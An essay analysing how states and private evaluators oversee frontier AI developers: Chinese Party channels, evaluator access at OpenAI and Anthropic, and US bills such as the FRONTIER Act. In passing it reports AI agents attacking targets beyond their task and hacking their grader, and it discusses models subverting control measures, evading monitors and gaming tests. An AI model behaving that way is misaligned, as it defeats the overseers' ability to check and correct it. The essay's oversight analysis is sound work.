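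Alibaba's case shows how little a Party organisation inside a company can achieve by itself. Alibaba had had a Party branch since 2000, but the branch did not stop the company's founder, Jack Ma, from publicly attacking China's financial regulators in October 2020. Nor did the branch protect Alibaba the following year, when the government used an ordinary regulator to fine the company about 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for monopolistic practices.

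### What is known about AI developers

There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has placed a resident safety inspector at DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu or Moonshot, five of the country's main AI developers. The Company Law applies to all five, so any of them with three or more Party members should have a Party branch. This inference from the rules is not evidence that any branch has ever asked about a training run.

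Registration is the state's most formal control over AI models. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before these rules applied, a gap that American testing before release also leaves.

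Officials or their associates sometimes visit AI companies. *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (ChinaTechNews, June 2026) reported that the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international body founded by the Chinese state, had visited several of its member companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and 360 Group. The committee looked at how the companies identify risks and reported that they had controls at every stage from training to public release, including internal safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

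The article is unsigned and openly hostile to Chinese regulation. It calls the visits a "sweeping inspection" but mentions no failures, penalties or follow-up visits. The committee was visiting its own members to gather material for international guidelines, so the visits may have been closer to a survey. Still, they covered training as well as finished products, which gave them a wider scope than the registration rules. The article names only one of the five developers, Alibaba.

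In early 2025, newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. If the reports are accurate, these limits resemble the security rules for American defence contractors more than a safety inspection, because they would be meant to keep people and knowledge in the country.

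In July 2026, several leading Chinese technology companies did not meet a visiting US commission that advises Congress on China. Analysts said this reflected Beijing's more selective approach to AI diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). No published order supports that explanation. The companies also had their own reasons to stay away, because the US was then accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

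The strongest claims about state direction come from the US Congress. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that China's AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They said that leading developers had support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and that Beijing had "reportedly" considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees received classified briefings and requested documents from American companies that use or adapt Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Those documents can show which models the companies use, but are unlikely to show which officials, if any, work in DeepSeek's offices. State funding also gives officials influence without placing anyone inside a company.

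### Whether these channels could detect dangerous AI

Chinese officials have much better access to their country's technology companies than American officials have to theirs, but they have used it mainly to look for things other than model misbehaviour. Wu Shugang could block ByteDance's choice of chief censor, but would have needed evaluation logs, checkpoints and people able to interpret them to find out whether a new model was helping to hide its own mistakes. The powers in the reported bylaws do not specifically cover any of these, though a director with a say in business strategy could presumably ask for them.

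Content review and safety oversight overlap a little. A team that red-teams a chatbot to see whether it will criticise the Party can also test whether it will explain how to make a weapon. But content review examines a model's public output, while a loss of control might begin during training or internal use, and censors have no reason to open the files from those stages.

A model released by Zhipu also raises doubts. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer put the model on a par with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu had published the model's weights, so anyone could download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

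Chinese officials may not have known what the model could do, or they may have known and approved, since the government wants Chinese open models to spread abroad. Either way, whatever official presence Zhipu had did not stop the release.

China could plausibly turn its existing channels to safety quickly. Party organisations and state directors are already in place, and the government could have them ask new questions without winning a court case. Officials have changed the purpose of these channels before. Party organisations in private companies used to deal largely with employees' grievances and moral guidance, but after 2012 the Party made them more useful for monitoring content and staff. Ma quotes an older description of them as a "sleeper cell to be activated in a crisis". A CAC official with a seat on the board could demand a briefing on a dangerous model within days.

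Giving state observers access to AI companies is probably easier than finding observers with enough expertise. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse and the examiners at JPMorgan had both access and specialist training, and still missed problems they were in a position to see. A propaganda official would know less about reinforcement learning than they knew about reactors and banks. China has researchers who could do the work, but the government would have to move them into these posts or have them train the people already there.

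The existing observers would also have mixed loyalties. A Party secretary who is also a vice-president wants the company's next model to succeed, and a city official whose job is to help local business would gain little by delaying it. Their reports would go to Party bodies whose priorities are political stability and economic growth. If one of those bodies decided a model was too dangerous, it could probably stop the work faster than an American agency could, because the company would have little chance of challenging the order. Many people in democracies would not want to copy the arrangement because of that same lack of any outside check.

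## Private evaluators now working inside AI companies

Chinese officials entered technology companies through state-controlled channels. American AI companies have instead invited in evaluators from private organisations. These arrangements are voluntary, so what the evaluators can see and how much they can tell the public depend on what each company agreed to.

### From pledges to deadlines

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face incident a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

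Embedding evaluators was the first of three steps in Amodei's plan, because someone outside the companies would have to check any promise to slow down. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. It promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei also wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

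Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because few employees can open every system in their company. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that month, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a more definite standard, the access that highly privileged employees have. It also called for safeguards for the evaluators' independence, including a ban on company ownership.

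OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work on 22 September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

A week later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", in the words of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge is much weaker than employee-like access, because a company could keep it by sending documents to an audit firm.

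On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal found no penalties for missing a deadline.

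### What the four organisations are doing at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, a period that pre-release tests miss. Each organisation is assessing its own subject.

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control and in line with the developer's intentions. Its six people have four months to examine four questions:

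- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert these methods
- whether demanding tests can provoke subversion
- whether subversion happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo Research selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, and relevant training data and test results. Apollo will also get records of changes that OpenAI made to training, the company's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It can question researchers who know the background, and OpenAI will supply the computing power for independent tests.

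METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, including cases that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample the run's checkpoints and read monitoring records and transcripts of what the model did during training and testing. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

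Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased one, and read each model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are not final.

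Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The open letter's rule against company ownership would have disqualified Goodfire if the sale had gone ahead.

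Some of this access predates the pledges. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5 and letting several of them read its chain of thought. The main additions in 2026 are the records of how OpenAI trained and monitored its models, and some contact with the people who did that work.

### Working conditions and disputes

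The evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the work begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Nuclear inspectors also go through security checks, but the NRC chooses them, not the plant's owner. A company with secrets worth billions of dollars has good reason to screen visitors, but it could also use that power to reject someone for past criticism.

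OpenAI also has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is normally a wait before someone can move between an overseer and the firm it oversees. These rules matter because AI companies and evaluators want to hire the same small group of specialists.

Transluce can ask for more than the agreement provides, and OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

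Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. It can also go directly to the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee has a duty only to the nonprofit's mission and, supposedly, the power to halt a model's release. This makes the committee a more independent judge than the executives, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure.

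### What the evaluators may publish

The contracts OpenAI described in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing their work. Anything the testers learned from an unreleased model was confidential, as were the contract terms. Readers of a test report therefore might not have known what the testers had agreed to leave out.

The new agreements let evaluators disclose much more about the conditions of their work. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Its two public reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detectability, will include the questions it could not assess. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

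The evaluators have less freedom to publish their evidence than their conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

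Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the programme is meant to examine internal use as well. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the Safety and Security Committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not.

Under a separate rule, Apollo Research cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a weekend. Apollo Research could look for the gap in the monitor's records and report the gap. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could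 not repeat what the engineer said.

This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the claims that are hardest to check by other means. Employees may also be careful about what they say, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information.

### How Anthropic's terms compare

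Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and office space. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

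The fullest account of METR's terms is in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. The table compares these terms with those that evaluators at OpenAI have described.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A list of models, records and systems for each project | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
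| Talking to employees | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks |
| Blocking publication | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | Anthropic gave up its veto |
| Redactions | Confidential or other non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
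| Explaining the limits | Evaluators can say how redactions affected their conclusions | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified |
| Length | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge |

On paper, Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator on nearly every point. METR's reports so far give a more mixed picture.

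On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment may have had its own agreement, so the redactions did not necessarily break Anthropic's October promise.

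Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, along with a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so outside experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

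A company's formal right to redact does not predict how much it will remove. In October METR had published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, under older terms that let the company veto the whole document. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The subject matter probably explains the difference. The October reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, while the November assessment relied on a large amount of private data about how Anthropic uses AI to build AI, which would be very useful to a competitor.

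The access led to a public disagreement. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. METR read a private version of the risk report and agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An evaluator that depended on pleasing Anthropic could easily have avoided the dispute by endorsing the low risk judgment and leaving out the threshold.

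### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

The known commitments at the other four companies that signed the accord are weaker. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but this commitment does not require the auditor to work on site, see unreleased models or publish anything.

Meta has used outside testers before, when Apollo Research assessed its Muse Spark model in May 2026. But testing a model for a company is much narrower than embedding, because the testers may learn little about how the company trained the model or how its employees use it. Google and xAI have agreed to let government testers examine models before release, but this testing has the same limitation.

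A company could therefore meet every December deadline without letting an evaluator into its offices. If the public comes to judge AI companies by the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic will have done more than it requires, and their rivals will have little reason to do the same.

### Whether limited access can support a firm conclusion

OpenAI says its programme fulfils its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce agrees, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also says that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

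Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Evaluators who rely on a list of documents have to guess which ones matter, and JPMorgan's own lists had left out the portfolio that lost billions.

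OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

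Both sides could be right, because how much access an evaluator needs depends on the question it is trying to answer. Transluce's question is fairly narrow. If it reads an evaluation and finds that a model could pass by recognising the test, it has found a real weakness, regardless of how many other records it has not seen.

One of the claims Apollo Research will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI. A single clear attempt would disprove this, but evaluators would need to examine a great deal of internal use to be confident there had been none. Reviewing only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged would not be enough, since a model good at subversion would try to avoid being flagged. If Apollo Research finds no attempts, readers will need to know how much of the internal use it was able to search.

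In September Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted less. That is defensible for a first attempt, especially since its reports will describe the limits, and refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's own account. But readers may remember that outside experts checked the models and forget what the reports said the experts could not see.

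According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection to treating evaluators as auditors. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. AI companies' safety claims are also mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather evaluators work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and publishing as much evidence as they can.

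Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work, independent scientists reach their own conclusions, and everyone judge the evaluators' work. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard this is. On many subjects, such as how well a monitor catches misbehaving agents, a company can share its methods without losing much to competitors, though it may have to hide details that would help an attacker. But a document showing how far AI has sped up AI research may be both evidence of danger and a trade secret. Publishing it could speed up the race that Amodei wanted to slow, while hiding it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

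### What a state observer would add, and what it might lack

These evaluators differ from a state observer mainly in that they need the company's permission. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more records. If it refuses, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can report the refusal publicly, but it cannot force OpenAI to hand the records over. Federal regulations, by contrast, require a nuclear plant's owner to let an NRC resident inspector into the control room, and an owner who refused would risk the plant's licence. Publicity does penalize a company that has promised openness, but it works best when the public already cares about the subject.

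Some of the evaluators depend less than ordinary auditors on money from the companies they inspect. Transluce is working at OpenAI unpaid. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, so it should be able to turn down a company's money. But even a well-funded evaluator needs companies to invite it back. Transluce hopes for broader access at OpenAI in 2027, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company this winter.

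The evaluators report to the public and to the company, and no government agency automatically receives the evidence that the public cannot see. Bank examiners do nearly the opposite. They can read confidential records and pass them to an agency, which keeps most of the findings secret. An agency could have read the material Anthropic redacted in November without showing it to Anthropic's competitors.

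None of the evaluators has the power to stop a training run or block a release. If METR found during its assessment that a training run was producing a dangerous model, it would have to persuade OpenAI to halt the run. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might be able to block the model's release, but evaluators cannot compel the committee to act. An observer from CAISSI would currently be in much the same position, because the government's testing agreements are also voluntary.

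Their stays are also short, lasting six weeks or four months, while a resident inspector can spend up to seven years at one plant. A short stay is enough to answer a defined question, but an evaluator who leaves in January will miss whatever OpenAI changes in February. The ongoing access Anthropic has promised would be closer to continuous supervision, if the company keeps its promise.

Governments would also struggle to match these organisations' experience and speed. Evaluators who have spent years testing models for deception are rare, and several of the best-known groups are already involved. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, whereas the NRC took from 1974 to 1981 to expand from a small trial to resident inspectors at every operating plant.

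Private evaluators' greatest advantage may be their right to publish. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and the public learned what supervisors had written about Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed. Less than four months after the date of Anthropic's July models, METR told the public that the models might have crossed a warning threshold, though nothing had yet gone wrong.

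## Proposals for government observers in AI companies, and the law they would need

Governments, like private evaluators, mostly need American AI companies' permission to see inside them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 allows developers to give the US government access to frontier models before release, but does not require it. CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in July that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A company could therefore decline further testing if it disliked the last round.

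Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement and has no legal right to insist. The European Union has more legal power. Under its AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. They mainly concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to overseeing a model that a company in California uses only internally.

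None of these arrangements stations an official permanently at a developer. As of early December 2026, everyone publicly known to be embedded in an American AI company comes from a private organisation. A government could have placed someone without announcing it, but a secret observer cannot reassure the public.

### Supervisors with discretion

Wills would start by having a legislature forbid companies to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would read regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and ask for more detail when something worried them. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

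Wills prefers this discretion to detailed rules because the technology changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. A rule written today could soon be obsolete, or could burden companies needlessly. The drawback of discretion is that companies may not know what a supervisor will demand next, and officials could treat rivals unequally or slow useful products.

The argument for continuous supervision is that danger in AI development can arise at any time. A company can also prepare for a scheduled inspection or a standard form, but preparing for an observer who may ask for anything is much harder.

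Most daily work would be light, consisting of frequent reports, automatic alerts from the company's monitoring systems and regular meetings. Occasionally the team would examine one subject in depth, for example by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. Supervisors would want roughly the same evidence that the company's safety staff use, such as a model's chain of thought, logs of its actions and a version of the model without safeguards. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

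A government can afford to watch firms this closely only when there are few of them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Only about half a dozen American companies work at the frontier of AI, although that number could grow if powerful models become cheaper to build.

### Private evaluators on call for the government

Leicht also wants permanent oversight of the whole company, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run or a training environment. But he would give the job to private evaluators, who would read the company's Slack, look through logs and ask to speak to executives.

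Leicht doubts that the government has enough people with the right skills, and several departments are fighting over control of AI policy. If one department built up a team of observers and then lost that fight, it might be reluctant to give up the team. Private evaluators could work for whichever department won, and they already know the staff at AI companies. Leicht expects that staff would stop posting in a safety team's chat channel if officials from the National Security Agency joined it.

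His plan does not need a new law. The White House would tell the companies that it wanted evaluators inside, and they would probably agree, since Anthropic and OpenAI would not want to risk their stock market listings by suing. If something went wrong, an official would call a chief executive and ask for the evaluators to investigate. Later the government could sign agreements or contracts with the evaluators, and eventually Congress could write the arrangement into law.

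This could begin within weeks, but it would last only as long as the White House stayed interested. A president who wanted a company to move faster could stop calling. Leicht acknowledges that he is trading one objectionable concentration of power for another, and he would prefer legislation if he thought Congress would pass it in time.

### Licensed private verifiers

Many lawmakers prefer a more formal version of private oversight. The government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license independent verification organisations, or IVOs, to check whether developers achieved it. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield. Supporters think that private verifiers understand AI better than an agency would, and that competition between them will keep their methods up to date. Daniel King of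 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly argues that licensed verifiers can adapt as models change, unlike detailed technical standards in a statute.

In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their approval would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study this approach. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed.

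LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would have the same reason to be lenient as any hired auditor. Nguyen and colleagues point out that credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers paid for the ratings.

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk would lose its own money if it was wrong. This gives insurers a much better incentive to be accurate than a hired verifier has, at least for moderate losses. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than all its capital and so has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten times that amount or a hundred times.

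Government staff could do the checking themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But it also warns that a required government test is only as strong as the agency's capacity. Under the framework it was discussing, developers could release a model if the government missed a testing deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

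### What the bills would allow

In June 2026 the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required large developers to hire licensed verifiers, give them "sufficient access" to company materials and let them report their audits to the agency now called CAISSI. The draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers.

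In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned part of that draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) became the main AI safety bill before Congress. It would give private organisations access to AI companies, but would not place government officials inside them or give officials a right of entry. Every "large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own published safety framework, with access to the necessary records, systems and staff. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the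 framework and the company's other precautions were good enough.

On request, a very large developer would have to give the verifier access to any unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. The access would cover internal use of models as well as public releases. The verifier could also demand to talk to employees, which currently requires OpenAI's approval. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect its secrets. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

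The bill would also require verifiers to send a report to a new under secretary of commerce at least every six months, at the same time as they send it to the company. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted evidence. A verifier that stayed on site at OpenAI would therefore come close to being an embedded state observer, but the bill does not require verifiers to stay on site.

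If a verifier decided that a model still in training posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have up to 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could order the company to suspend the training. If the danger was too urgent for advance notice, the order could take effect as soon as the company received it. An imminent catastrophic risk means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

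The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The first order would expire within 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the risk was still imminent. Courts could block the first order only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

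The verifier would have much less leverage over a risk that was serious but not yet imminent. It could recommend corrections, and the company would have to reply within 14 days. The bill lists penalties for refusing access and failing to report, but not for rejecting a recommendation. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and an AI company could similarly accumulate unresolved recommendations.

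Even the bill's standard for acceptable safety is lenient. A developer would need enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that test to justify considerable danger. Verifiers also have no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk.

The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would make Leicht's telephone calls harder to back up with a threat. States could not use their own inspectors instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

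Other proposals differ most in who could stop a model. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Energy Department test powerful models before companies could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, relied on private evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could then block the model only by going to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

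| Proposal | Who would examine the company | Access | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Models that companies submit for testing | No sale before testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and, at very large developers, licensed verifiers | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Periodic evaluation of the company and its models | A judge, if the risk is imminent |
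| Amodei's principles | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | "Roughly employee-like" for the embedded evaluators | The government, if the risk is unacceptable |

Critics attacked Anthropic's draft at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted because some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

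Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself without people, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. The biggest change from the October draft is that Amodei did not insist that the risk be imminent. The evaluators would still not have to be government staff.

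LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority, but an academic whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto new regulation. Any law in 2027 would probably need Republican votes, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have realised.

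### When an inspector needs a judge

A law creating government observers would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the back of the shop without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made such warrants easy to get. The inspector doesn't have to suspect a violation, and can instead show that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

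A warrant of this kind suits a visit much better than it suits an observer stationed permanently at a company, because nobody can describe in advance what that observer will look at over two years.

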